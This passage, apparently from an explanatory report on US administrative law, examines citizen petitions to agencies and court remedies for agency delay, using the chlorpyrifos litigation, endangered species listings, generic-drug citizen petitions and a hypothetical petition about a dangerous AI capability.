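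Those three months may have mattered more than anything else in the case. In November 2016 EPA published a new assessment, which estimated that for children aged one to two, exposure from food alone was 140 times the level of concern. EPA stood by its proposal to revoke all the tolerances. The administration changed in January, and on 29 March 2017 Scott Pruitt, the new Administrator, denied the petition. EPA's order described the science as "unresolved" and left the question of safety to a periodic review that could last until 2022. The outgoing administration might not have met the December deadline, but the extension allowed it to leave office without deciding.

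The groups asked the court to step in again, arguing that EPA's denial wasn't a real answer. But when they asked for mandamus in 2014, they had accepted that EPA's response could be "a final denial order" (quoted in the court's order on FindLaw). In *Pesticide Action Network North America v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), the Ninth Circuit wrote that EPA had "dragged its heels for nearly a decade" but had "now done what we ordered it to do". Anyone who disagreed with the denial had to file objections with EPA and wait for a ruling on them before going to court.

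EPA had still not ruled on the objections after 14 months, and in August 2018 a panel of the court ordered it to revoke the tolerances. A larger panel set that ruling aside and in April 2019 gave EPA 90 days to rule on the objections instead. EPA rejected them in July 2019. Only then, almost 12 years after the petition, did the groups have an undisputed right to a court hearing on whether EPA's decision was correct.

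They won that hearing on 29 April 2021, by two votes to one, in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021). Judge Jed Rakoff's opinion turned on the words "leave in effect". By denying the petition EPA had left the tolerances in effect, and it admitted that it had done so without finding them safe. The law forbids that, whatever EPA thought of the petitioners' evidence. Rakoff gave EPA 60 days from the date the judgment took effect either to revoke the tolerances or to reduce them to levels it could certify as safe. (EPA's website gives the limit as 90 days, but the ruling gives 60.)

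Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting, thought the majority had misread the statute and overruled EPA on technical questions that the agency understood better. He also warned that a 60-day limit would probably determine which of the two options EPA took. EPA did take the quicker one, revoking every tolerance in August 2021, and the ban on food uses took effect on 28 February 2022.

Growers and a manufacturer challenged the ban in the Eighth Circuit, which covers much of the Midwest. They pointed out that in 2020 EPA had proposed keeping 11 crop uses, with limits on where and how much farmers could spray. EPA replied that the proposal wasn't final and that it had to consider exposure from all uses together. On 2 November 2023 the court annulled the ban as "arbitrary and capricious", because EPA had treated revocation as its only choice when it could have modified the tolerances. The old tolerances came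 back on 28 December, 22 months after the ban began.

In *Incorrect & Pernicious*, a law review note on the litigation, Chervenak argues that the Eighth Circuit got this wrong. Even if it did, Bybee's worry about the deadline looks reasonable in hindsight. According to an EPA update, the Ninth Circuit had told the agency to act without public comment or further fact-finding, and a rule made that way is easier to attack for ignoring an alternative. But EPA had already had almost 14 years to consider alternatives, and the court set a short deadline because the agency had used up longer ones.

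The Eighth Circuit set no timetable for EPA's next steps. In December 2024, seven weeks before the administration changed again, EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024) proposed to revoke all the tolerances except those for the 11 crops. It still described the 2007 petition as pending. The comment period closed in March 2025. The old tolerances stay in effect until EPA issues a final rule, as EPA's *Chlorpyrifos* page explains, but manufacturers have voluntarily cancelled the other food uses, and spraying the chemical on those crops has been illegal since July 2025. EPA estimated that keeping only the 11 uses could cut the amount farmers apply by 70% from past levels.

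EPA planned to complete an interim decision in 2026 as part of its periodic review. In July, almost 19 years after the petition was filed, the Office of Representative Fischbach (2026) published a letter in which 15 members of Congress urged the agency to protect farmers' access to chlorpyrifos and described the review as "ongoing".

So the groups have obtained much of what they wanted, though it's hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed. Some states acted much faster. Hawaii's legislature passed a ban in June 2018 that took effect in January 2019, with temporary permits for some users until the end of 2022. California ended most sales in 2020.

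### What a court can order

A court that finds unreasonable delay can order the agency to answer by a set date, require progress reports, and keep the case open in case the agency delays again. Under *Norton*, it normally can't tell the agency what the answer should be. This is why the agency could respond to the 2015 order by refusing the petition, and the court had to accept the refusal as compliance.

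The 2021 order went further because the statute left EPA with less choice. Congress had allowed EPA to keep a tolerance only if the agency found it safe, and EPA couldn't make that finding. Rakoff still let EPA choose between revoking the tolerances and lowering them. A petitioner who wants protection rather than just a reply therefore needs a statute that specifies what the agency must do once it finds a danger. Most statutes give agencies more discretion. If EPA had been allowed to weigh the risk to children against the cost to farmers, as it was before Congress changed the law in 1996, the groups would probably have lost in 2021.

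A court order's effect also depends on whether the agency obeys it. For *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, Parrillo (2018) searched thousands of court records for cases in which judges considered holding federal agencies in contempt. He found that judges make contempt findings, but higher courts almost never let them impose fines or imprisonment. The findings work mainly by shaming officials, which helps explain why the Ninth Circuit kept setting new deadlines when the EPA missed the old ones.

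### When the agency says no: *Massachusetts v. EPA*

The leading case on an outright refusal is *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which began in October 1999 when 19 organisations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for any air pollutant emitted by vehicles if the Administrator judges that it contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare.

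EPA refused in September 2003. It argued that the Act didn't give it authority over greenhouse gases, and that regulating them would be unwise even if it did. Among other things, it thought regulation might weaken the president's bargaining position in climate negotiations with other countries.

The Supreme Court ruled against EPA in April 2007, by five votes to four. It held that Massachusetts had standing because the state was losing coastal land to rising seas. The Court also explained why the presumption in *Heckler* against reviewing refusals to enforce doesn't cover refusals to make rules. Agencies refuse rulemaking petitions less often than they decline to enforce, the disputes are more likely to be about law, and the agency has to explain its refusal publicly. Courts still review these refusals very deferentially.

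On the merits, Justice John Paul Stevens held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. EPA could decline to regulate them if it found that they didn't contribute to climate change or reasonably explained why it couldn't or wouldn't decide the question. But its reasons had to come from the statute. Foreign policy had nothing to do with whether the gases endanger health or welfare, so EPA couldn't rely on it.

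Stevens required EPA to reconsider but set no deadline, and he did not order it to regulate or to find a danger. EPA made the finding in December 2009, after a change of president and more than ten years after the petition. The finding supported federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles for over a decade. In February 2026 EPA repealed both the finding and the vehicle limits, arguing that the Act doesn't authorise it to regulate cars to address global climate change. Health and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court.

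The petitioners in this case got further than the chlorpyrifos groups did in their first ten years, in large part because EPA refused their petition. The refusal took almost four years, but it allowed them to argue about whether EPA's reasons were lawful. The chlorpyrifos groups spent their first ten years arguing about whether EPA was late. An agency that wants to avoid a ruling on its reasons is therefore often better off not answering a petition.

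### How often delay claims succeed

Reliable figures on how often delay claims succeed are scarce, and a simple success rate would be misleading because many claims end without a ruling when the agency answers after being sued. EPA partially answered the chlorpyrifos petition in July 2012, three months after the first mandamus petition. The lawsuit probably prompted that answer, but any tally of judgments would count it as a loss for the groups.

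The rulings below give a rough idea of how much delay courts have tolerated. They are well-known cases, not a representative sample. Besides the two on chlorpyrifos, they are *Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers v. OSHA* (1998) and *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (2002), both about a workplace carcinogen; *In re American Rivers* (2004); *In re A Community Voice* (2017); and *Da Costa v. Immigration Investor Program Office* (2023).

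| Subject | Year of ruling | Wait so far | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium in workplaces | 1998 | Nearly 5 years | No order |
| Chromium in workplaces | 2002 | Over 9 years | Agency must make a rule, on a timetable to be settled |
| Effect of dams on fish | 2004 | Over 6 years | Answer due in 45 days |
| Chlorpyrifos | 2013 | Nearly 6 years | No order |
| Chlorpyrifos | 2015 | Nearly 8 years | Answer or proposed rule due in 12 weeks |
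| Lead in household dust | 2017 | Over 8 years | Proposed rule due in 90 days |
| Investors' immigration petitions | 2023 | About 4½ years | No order |

In *American Rivers*, the D.C. Circuit wrote that a reasonable time is typically counted "in weeks or months, not years". The table suggests that in practice courts become less tolerant of delay at around six years.

Courts can move faster when they think people are dying. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Auchter* (1983), the D.C. Circuit considered a delay in regulating ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. The workplace safety agency planned to issue a final rule about three years after announcing that it might regulate the gas. The court found that too long, given the danger to workers and their children, and ordered the agency to propose a rule within 30 days. The ruling came a year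 before *TRAC*, and the evidence of harm was unusually strong.

### Does a court order just move one petitioner up the queue?

The classic statement of this objection is *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991). Barr made generic drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration was taking far longer to review its applications than the 180 days the law allowed. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to order it to hurry. The court reasoned that putting Barr first would push every other applicant back a place and produce "no net gain", and that the agency was better placed than a court to decide how to use its staff. The same reasoning largely decided *Da Costa*, in which the investors were waiting in line with thousands of others.

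This seems right where the applications are similar and the agency takes them in a sensible order. The objection is much weaker for a case like the chlorpyrifos petition, which wasn't in a line of near-identical requests. By 2015 EPA had also done most of the scientific work but still hadn't made a decision, which takes less staff time than another round of study.

A second reply is that the fourth *TRAC* factor already deals with the problem. An agency that is short of staff can tell the court what work it would have to drop, and the court can refuse an order or allow more time, as the Ninth Circuit did in 2013. The objection should carry less weight when the agency only says that it is busy. It's also hard to say that petitions are waiting in a queue if one can sit for eight years without moving forward.

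A denial takes little work to issue, but a hurried one, as in 2017, may just move the delay to a later stage, and defending it in court uses up the staff time that the order was supposed to save. I am therefore less convinced by the reply that answering takes the agency little work because it can always say no.

### An illustration: a petition about a dangerous AI capability

Suppose Congress has given an agency the power to make safety rules for AI models but has set no deadline for answering petitions. A group of security researchers finds that a widely available model can break into hospital networks without human help. They petition the agency to make developers test for this ability and restrict access to models that have it. Eighteen months later, the agency has only acknowledged the petition, so the researchers ask a court for a writ of mandamus ordering it to answer.

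The rule of reason would probably favour the agency. Eighteen months is short compared with the delays in the table, and the agency could say, as EPA did, that the science is complex and still changing. If it also offered a firm date, a court would very likely wait to see whether the agency met it. The second factor wouldn't help either side much unless the statute set a timetable.

The researchers' best arguments would be the danger to patients and the seriousness of the harm if they are right. *Auchter* would be a useful precedent, but the court in that case had good evidence about exposed workers, whereas these researchers would be describing attacks that hadn't happened. If the agency dealt only with AI safety, it could also repeat the argument that succeeded for EPA in 2013, that all of its work concerns serious dangers and so this petition isn't special. It could then invoke the fourth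 factor by listing the other models it was examining. The sixth factor would help the researchers only by sparing them from having to prove bad faith.

The petitioners would probably lose, at least the first time, and they may not get a useful second chance. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex six months later, so a developer might replace the model in the petition more than once in 18 months. The second chlorpyrifos mandamus petition took 11 months to decide, longer than the gap between those two releases. The nearly six years of delay that the Ninth Circuit tolerated in 2013 is longer than the period from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2026.

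The researchers could reduce the problem by petitioning about the capability rather than one named model, so that the agency couldn't close the file when the developer withdrew the model. They could also point out that delay favours developers, who keep releasing models in the meantime. A court might accept that as a reason to apply the rule of reason more strictly to AI, though none of the rulings above goes that far.

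Congress could help more by setting a deadline. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA has 90 days to grant or deny certain petitions. If it denies a petition or doesn't answer in time, the petitioner can go straight to court. In November 2016 a coalition used this procedure to ask EPA to stop fluoride from being added to drinking water. EPA refused within about three months. The coalition then spent more than seven years in court before a judge ruled in its favour.

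## Who files petitions and why: endangered species and generic drugs

A duty to answer petitions helps whoever files them, and the filer may not have the public's safety in mind. Two long-running US petition systems, both open to anyone, show how much this matters. Conservation groups are the main users of the first, which handles requests to protect species under the Endangered Species Act. Drug companies make heavy use of the second, which handles requests for the FDA to act on medicines and the other products it regulates.

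### How a species gets protection

A species gets very little from the Endangered Species Act until the government lists it as threatened or endangered. The US Fish and Wildlife Service makes this decision for land and freshwater species. A petition to list a species goes through these steps:

1. The Service has 90 days, where practicable, to decide whether the petition contains substantial information that listing may be warranted. If this "90-day finding" is negative, the petition ends there.
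2. If it is positive, the Service reviews the species' condition and publishes a "12-month finding", due a year after the petition arrived. It can find that listing is warranted, not warranted, or "warranted but precluded", which means that other species are more urgent.
3. If listing is warranted, the Service proposes a rule and normally has another year to make it final.

A species whose listing is "precluded" becomes a candidate and waits, sometimes for decades. The Service has to publish its reasons. Courts can review those reasons, according to a Ninth Circuit ruling on Justia. The Conversation explains that citizens can sue if the Service misses a deadline or declines to list a species.

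### Do outsiders choose worse species?

Critics say that environmental groups pick species for political reasons, such as stopping a development, rather than because the species are in danger. Legal Planet's *Petitions, agency expertise and dispersed information in environmental law* (2010) cites Justice Stephen Breyer among those with a broader complaint, that public pressure makes the regulation of environmental risks less rational. The usual reply is that outside pressure helps prevent regulatory capture, but this doesn't address whether outsiders choose well.

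Biber and Brosi studied the U.S. list of protected species in *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?* (2010). They found that species identified through petitions and lawsuits were "at least as deserving of protection" as those the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service identified by itself.

In 2012 they published a further analysis of 913 species that the Service had listed since 1986. They used the Service's scores for how close each species was to extinction, whether it was a full species or a subspecies, and whether protecting it would conflict with development. Species that outsiders had petitioned for or sued over faced greater threats than those the Service had chosen on its own (p = 0.0005, so chance is an unlikely explanation). Most of the difference seems to come from the lawsuits. Species that had been the subject of a lawsuit were significantly more threatened than the rest (p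 = 0.0027), but petitioned species were not (p = 0.093).

The critics may still be right about motives. The species outsiders chose were more likely than the Service's to conflict with development and more likely to be subspecies. But among species that conflicted with development, the outsiders' choices were still somewhat more threatened than the Service's (p = 0.046). Development is one of the main reasons species decline, so a group looking for an endangered animal to block a housing project will often find one that is truly endangered.

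Biber and Brosi's explanation for why the Service would miss these species is partly political, according to Schiff (2012) in *Does "democracy" help the Endangered Species Act?*. A species that few people have heard of and that stands in the way of development has little political support. The United States also has more than 100,000 plant and animal species, and amateur and academic specialists know many of them better than the Service's staff do.

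The 2012 analysis covers only species that the Service eventually listed, so it leaves out weak petitions that took staff time to reject. Biber and Brosi found that petitioned species were listed at a higher rate than the Service's own candidates, but they couldn't test this statistically because of differences in how the data were collected. Their data also include hardly any species from the very large petitions that began in 2007, because the Service had decided so few of them. The evidence is therefore good that outsiders find real hazards an agency would otherwise neglect, but much weaker that the average petition is worth the time it takes to answer.

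### Twelve years in the queue

*Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) measured how long 1,338 species spent in review between 1973 and 2014. The median was 12.1 years, about six times the two years the law allows for a species that an outsider has proposed. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Service because the study also covers species that nobody petitioned for, but the gap is large even allowing for that. Plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates. The island night lizard was listed in just over a year, while a prairie orchid took nearly 15 years.

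In the study, when someone sued to get a proposed rule, the species had already waited 4.19 years longer than species that nobody sued over. For suits over final rules, the difference was 0.70 years. This indicates that litigants went after the worst delays, as one would want. It doesn't show how much time a lawsuit saves, which would require a comparison with equally delayed species that had no lawsuit. Center for Biological Diversity's *Study* (2016), a press release, nevertheless has "Lawsuits Hasten Process for Protections" in its headline. Greenwald works for the Center, which files many of these petitions and lawsuits. The headline's claim is plausible, given what deadline suits did at EPA, but the difference in waiting times doesn't establish it.

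Money and politics both affected how many species the Service listed each year. Puckett and colleagues found that larger listing budgets led to more listings, and that the number also varied between periods that roughly matched presidencies. A Center for Biological Diversity release republished by Common Dreams (2016) puts the totals at 499 species under Clinton, 62 in George W. Bush's eight years, and 232 under Obama by August 2016. According to the release, the Service itself has asked Congress since 1998 to cap its spending on listing. A cap stops court-ordered listing work from draining the Service's other programmes, but it also means that a court can order the Service to decide faster without giving it more money.

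### Petitions for hundreds of species at once

For over a decade before 2007, the Service received petitions for about 20 species a year. In the summer of 2007, the group now called WildEarth Guardians filed two petitions covering 681 species in the West and Southwest. In 2010 the Center for Biological Diversity petitioned for 404 more in the Southeast. Over four years the Service received petitions for more than 1,230 species, about as many as it had listed since the Act began.

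Wilde (2014), in *Evaluating the Endangered Species Act*, calls the combination of these "mega-petitions", court review and tight budgets a "costly dilemma". In a Nature report (2012), Frazer, a Service official, agreed that citizens play an essential part in the system, but said that a petition for 53 amphibians and reptiles across the country would take substantial effort just to coordinate, because the experts on them worked in so many places.

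The large petitions varied a lot in quality, so an agency can't judge a petition by its length alone. In early 2009 the Service rejected 435 of WildEarth Guardians' 681 species at the 90-day stage for lack of substantial information. In 2011 it accepted 374 of the Center's 404 species for full review.

The Service has tried several remedies.

Under a 1996 policy, the Fish and Wildlife Service only had to reply promptly to a petition that was identical or equivalent to a pending one. This was sensible for true duplicates, but the Service also treated petitions as redundant when it had already made the species a candidate for listing on its own initiative. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that this didn't satisfy the Endangered Species Act, because a petitioner was entitled to a published finding with reasons, which candidate status alone didn't provide.

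**The 2011 settlements.** By 2010 the Service faced so many deadline suits that the courts combined them into one proceeding. Tutchton (2014), a former general counsel of WildEarth Guardians who worked on the litigation, describes how it was settled. The Service agreed to decide by September 2016 whether to propose protection for each of the 251 species then on its candidate list, and to issue overdue findings on hundreds of others. WildEarth Guardians agreed to petition for no more than ten species a year in the meantime.

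The Service largely kept to this schedule, so the settlements cleared most of the old candidates. But much of the backlog moved to species with positive 90-day findings, because each of those findings created a duty to make a 12-month finding and the Service didn't have the staff to make them. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Launched to Speed Endangered Species Act Protection for 417 Species* (2016) announced a notice of intent to sue over 417 species that had no 12-month finding. According to Agri-Pulse (2016), all 417 had received positive 90-day findings, and some of the 12-month findings were seven years late.

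**Triage and the one-species rule.** In 2016 the Service published criteria for deciding which overdue reviews to do first, giving priority to species in the most danger, and drew up a seven-year work plan. This made the order of reviews easier to defend but didn't add staff to do them. The same year, a new rule limited each petition to one species and required petitioners to notify the affected states at least 30 days before filing.

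The one-species rule didn't affect petitions the Service already had. A determined group can still file a hundred separate petitions, but it has to make a case for each species, which should discourage careless petitions. It's hard to tell how much the rule reduced new filings. The backlog was still large more than three years after the rule, when the Center sued in February 2020 over missing decisions on 241 species.

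*Program for protecting species under Endangered Species Act badly needs a jump-start* (Greenwald, 2016) quotes a critic who accused the Center of looking for species "under every rock and in every crevice" and then suing when the Service missed "rigid, artificial deadlines". The critic is right that a group can create the missed deadlines it later sues over. But most of the 417 species came from petitions that the Service had examined and found plausible, and the main problem with those petitions was their number.

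### How a petition can protect a monopoly

A company that wants to sell a generic drug, a cheaper copy of a brand-name medicine, doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials. It files a shorter application showing, among other things, that its version delivers the same amount of the active ingredient at the same rate. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) reports that the first generic usually costs 5% to 25% less than the brand, and that the price falls to about half the brand's with two generics on the market and about a quarter with six or more. It also reports that the brand loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year.

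The maker of a brand-name drug can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA not to approve a generic version until the applicant has done more tests. These petitions are often long and technical. If the FDA decides to address the petition's arguments before approving the generic, the brand keeps its monopoly in the meantime, even if every argument turns out to be wrong.

A petition costs almost nothing compared with the money at stake. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) reports that Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug, had US sales of $7.9 billion in 2014, or nearly $2 billion every three months. It also cites an earlier study in which petitioning delayed generic versions of the sleeping pill Ambien for more than three years, at a cost of $3.1 billion.

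### Who files drug petitions, and how late

Feldman and colleagues collected 1,790 citizen petitions filed with the FDA between 2000 and 2012, on subjects from eggs to knee implants. They read the drug petitions and kept the 249 that could delay a generic drug, leaving out petitions from advocacy groups. They didn't judge whether the arguments had merit. These 249 made up 14% of all the petitions, and the yearly share rose from 4% in 2000 to 21% in 2010.

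Of the 158 petitions in the study for which the generic's approval date was available, 33 arrived in the last six months before approval, more than in any other six-month period. Among petitions filed after Congress changed the law in 2007, 46% arrived in the last year before approval. Generic applications in the study took about four years on average, and a company with a real safety concern should usually raise it early.

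The timing alone wouldn't prove much, because some of this pattern may be innocent. Generic applications are confidential, so a brand company may not know what is in one until late. The 2007 law made the FDA answer petitions faster, which by itself shortens the time between a petition and an approval. When the researchers measured timing as a share of each application's total duration, petitions were spread fairly evenly, although after 2007 they tended to come later.

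The outcomes are harder to explain away. Carrier and Minniti studied the 124 petitions against pending generics that people filed under the 2007 law from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies made up 108 of the 118 filers they counted, or 92%. The FDA made 109 substantive decisions and denied 100 of them, also 92%. The study also found that:

- 39% of the brand-name products involved had a petition filed within six months of the expiry of a patent or other exclusive right, and the FDA denied 98% of these late petitions.
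- The average petition more than doubled in length in five years, and the FDA granted only 3% of those that were longer than average.
- The FDA approved six generics on the same day it denied a petition against them, and another 17 in the same month.

Bayer filed a petition about Mirena, a contraceptive device, one day before a patent on it expired. Teva filed eight petitions to protect its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone.

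The 92% figure depends on how one counts mixed decisions. The FDA often grants part of a petition, and Carrier and Minniti read each of these decisions to decide which side had won in substance. In one, the agency refused every request for more testing and "granted" only a request to disclose its methods, so they counted it as a denial. FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* doesn't make this adjustment. Of 265 petitions resolved by September 2023, it counts 71% as denied, 4% granted, 22% partly granted, and 3% withdrawn. Most petitions fail on either count. A denied petition isn't necessarily dishonest, but a company that keeps filing after losing nine times out of ten probably gains from filing even when it loses.

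### The 150-day limit

Congress tried to fix the problem in 2007 with section 505(q) of the drug statute, which forbids the FDA to delay a generic because of a petition unless the agency finds that delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA must answer within 150 days, down from 180 before 2012, and can't extend the deadline for any reason, even with the petitioner's consent. Petitioners must state when they learned of the concern they raise and certify that they didn't hold the petition back. The FDA can also dismiss a petition if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

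Feldman and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the law had shortened delays but hadn't stopped the tactic. A few months of extra sales could still be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The FDA had never used its power to dismiss petitions outright. It described the standard as "extremely difficult to meet", since it has to show both that the petitioner had a bad motive and that the petition has no substance.

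By the FDA's count, only six petitions delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, holding up eight generics for 9 to 138 days. That count is too low, because it leaves out generics that weren't ready for approval when the 150 days ran out, even if answering the petition had put staff behind. Still, after 2007 petitions may have caused long delays for fewer generics than the number of suspicious petitions suggests.

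Filings have since fallen sharply. The FDA received only four section 505(q) petitions in the year to September 2023, the latest year covered by the reports on its *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* page, and none delayed an approval. The agency thinks guidance it issued in September 2019 may have contributed to the fall. In it, the FDA said it would refer petitions meant mainly to cause delay to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and name those petitions in its reports to Congress. The guidance also set out which petitions the FDA treats as falling under section 505(q), so some of the fall may reflect a change in counting.

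Congress presumably didn't intend the deadline to delay other petitions, but FDA says the law makes it put petitions with a deadline ahead of the rest, including petitions that raise safety concerns. It has met the deadlines partly by taking staff off other work. A consumer group's request for a warning about heart attacks has no 150-day limit, so it may wait while the agency answers a company trying to keep out a competitor. When a legislature sets a deadline for only one kind of petition, the others are likely to slow down.

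### An attempt to punish serial filing

Vancocin is an antibiotic for a serious gut infection. Its maker, ViroPharma (later bought by Shire), faced generic competition after the FDA indicated that lab tests of how the capsules dissolve might be enough, without trials on patients. ViroPharma then made 43 submissions between 2006 and 2012, according to a summary on Midpage. The FTC considered 24 filings on a single petition meritless. In April 2012 the FDA rejected the petition as "unsupported" and approved three generics. Vancocin lost 70% of its sales within a few months, according to FDLI's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020).

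The FTC sued in February 2017, nearly five years later, when Shire had already sold Vancocin. It asked for an injunction and restitution under section 13(b) of its statute, which lets it go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2019), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that a past violation and a reasonable likelihood of another were enough to sue under that section. The FTC had admitted that Shire wasn't currently breaking the law, and its complaint didn't allege that Shire was about to. Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019) reports that the court upheld the dismissal, even though the filings had delayed generics for years and earned the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

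The appeals court didn't decide whether the filings were illegal. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, people can petition the government without breaking competition law unless the petition is a sham. Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission's Wings* notes that the trial court had rejected Shire's attempt to use this defence. The FTC's theory therefore survived, but Shire kept the money. In 2021 the Supreme Court made such cases even less useful by ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) doesn't allow the FTC to recover money.

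The FTC might have avoided the problem with section 13(b) by suing earlier. But it would then have had to argue that the petition was baseless while the FDA, which understood the science much better, was still considering it.

The Stop STALLING Act (U.S. Congress, *S. 1095*, 2025) would give the FTC clearer powers to act against baseless petitions meant to delay a generic drug. According to PolicySoup's *Stop STALLING Act* page, the FTC could seek civil penalties based on either the petitioner's revenue or a daily fine. If the health department refers a petition as an attempt at delay, the law would presume that it was part of a sham series. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and a Senate committee approved it in April 2025. A committee also approved an earlier version, according to the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, but Congress hasn't enacted it.

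### What separates useful petitions from obstructive ones

The two systems look alike on paper, but they reward different behaviour:

| Feature | Species petitions | Petitions against generic drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may file | Anyone | Anyone |
| First check | The petition must contain substantial information | Outright dismissal requires proof of a bad motive and no valid issue |
| While the petition is pending | The species usually stays unprotected | The brand may keep its monopoly, though the 2007 law limits this |
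| Time limit | 12 months for the main finding, often missed | 150 days, usually met |

The third row matters most. A conservation group gains little from an unanswered petition, so it has a reason to write one that the Service can accept quickly. A drug company may profit from each week its petition goes unanswered, which gives it a reason to make the petition long and file it late. An agency can therefore learn a lot about a petition by asking whether the petitioner benefits from delay.

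Feldman and colleagues suggest removing the reward by letting the generic go on sale as planned and dealing with the petition separately. They think this may be the most effective of the remedies they consider. But people could take an unsafe drug in the meantime, so section 505(q) lets the FDA delay an approval if the agency itself finds a danger to public health.

Legislators writing a law on AI hazard reports would face the same choice. A report under SB 53 doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, so a rival has little to gain from filing a bad report. If a report automatically paused a release, rivals would have a strong incentive to file just before launch. Letting the oversight body order a pause after reviewing the evidence would be safer.

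The Service can reject a petition at the start if it contains too little information, which staff can judge by reading it. To dismiss a petition over its purpose, the FDA has to work out what the petitioner was trying to do, and it has found this so difficult that it went years without using that power. Judging a petition's content works better than judging the petitioner's motive, partly because people with selfish motives are sometimes right, as Biber and Brosi found for species.

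This is also a reason not to restrict who may file. Feldman and colleagues call a ban on competitors petitioning against generics "simplistic" because drug companies may know the most about a drug's problems. In 2011 two drug makers asked the FDA to limit certain potentially DNA-damaging impurities in the painkiller oxycodone, and the agency agreed to the main request. A ban on competitors' petitions could have blocked this petition too. AI developers may likewise be the first to notice a danger in a rival's model.

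Penalties are the hardest feature to get right. They have to outweigh months of monopoly profits and take effect while the company still sells the product. A penalty based on revenue would do this with little risk to a researcher or a charity that sells nothing. A daily fine could deter them from filing, while a company with a billion-dollar drug might simply pay it.

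## Requests to US agencies to act on AI

Species petitions and generic-drug petitions each have their own rules, but someone who wants a US agency to make a rule about AI usually has to rely on a general right in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets any "interested person" petition for "the issuance, amendment, or repeal of a rule". Someone who wants action against one company's product usually has even less to rely on.

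### The right to petition for a rule

The right to petition agencies for rulemaking dates from 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* describes it as a compromise between conservatives in Congress, who wanted people to have a way to take grievances to the New Deal's new agencies, and liberals, who accepted one as long as it didn't demand too much of those agencies. The right covers independent commissions as well as ordinary departments, and a petition can ask for guidance as well as a binding rule.

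The agency has to answer within a reasonable time, but the Act sets no deadline and leaves each agency to decide how it will consider petitions. If the agency refuses a petition, it normally has to briefly state its grounds. A successful petition only starts the process, because the agency usually still has to propose a rule, take public comments and issue a final version.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, studied how agencies respond to petitions. Its *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2014) reports that few agencies had official procedures for handling them, and that some staff didn't know their own agency's procedures. Some petitioners struggled to find out what had happened to their petitions.

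ACUS recommended that agencies commit to answering petitions within a stated period, such as 6, 12 or 18 months, and publish a log of those still pending. It also advised them not to "reflexively cite only resource constraints" when they refuse. These improvements would take few resources, but they are only recommendations. A missed target alone probably wouldn't lead a court to intervene, but a petitioner could cite it as evidence of unreasonable delay, as happened with EPA's broken promises in the chlorpyrifos case.

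### Who wins rulemaking petitions

If agencies can largely choose which petitions to take up, they may favour the companies they regulate. Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, tested this by tracing 290 petitions that people filed between 2000 and 2016 with three agencies, which regulate consumer products, meat and poultry, and road vehicles. The article's percentages give the following counts (one petition didn't fit any of the four groups):

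| Petitioner | Petitions | Answered by the end of the study | Granted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 41 | 30 (73%) | 6 (15%) |
| Public interest groups | 78 | 35 (45%) | 12 (15%) |
| Single businesses | 98 | 68 (69%) | 23 (23%) |
| Industry associations | 72 | 42 (58%) | 22 (31%) |

Petitions from businesses and their associations succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 15% for all other petitioners. Among petitions that got an answer, the success rates were 41% and 28%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028).

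Walters nevertheless found little evidence of capture. Businesses tended to make smaller requests, and nearly half of their petitions sought technical changes, compared with 11% of other petitions. In 2007, car makers asked the road safety agency to update a list of child seats for airbag tests because some were no longer in production. An agency can grant a request like that without favouring anyone. Walters also reasoned that if big companies were using petitions to burden their rivals, single businesses that asked for new regulation should have succeeded especially often. They succeeded less often than single businesses that asked for less regulation (26% against 42% of answered petitions).

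The response rates are more worrying, since a petitioner who gets no answer has no decision to challenge. Agencies answered fewer than half of the petitions from public interest groups. Some of the gap between these groups and businesses is probably due to timing. Business petitions were concentrated in the George W. Bush years, while the number from other petitioners stayed fairly steady, so the average business petition had more time to get an answer before the study ended.

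Few petitions changed much, whoever filed them. Only 40 of the 290 had led to a final rule by the end of the study. The median wait for an answer was 573 days, and the longest was almost ten and a half years. Walters found that petitions for substantive changes were less likely to become final rules than technical ones, which is discouraging for anyone seeking a new set of rules for AI. An individual can still succeed with a narrow request. Justine May's motorhome kept blowing out its tyres under the weight of its built-in equipment, so she petitioned for a rule on disclosing how much such vehicles can carry, and the agency acted on it.

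### Deepfakes in campaign advertisements

Public Citizen, a consumer group, also made a fairly narrow request. On 16 May 2023 it asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to clarify that the federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deceptive advertisements made with AI. The ban prohibits candidates from posing as their opponents in damaging ways.

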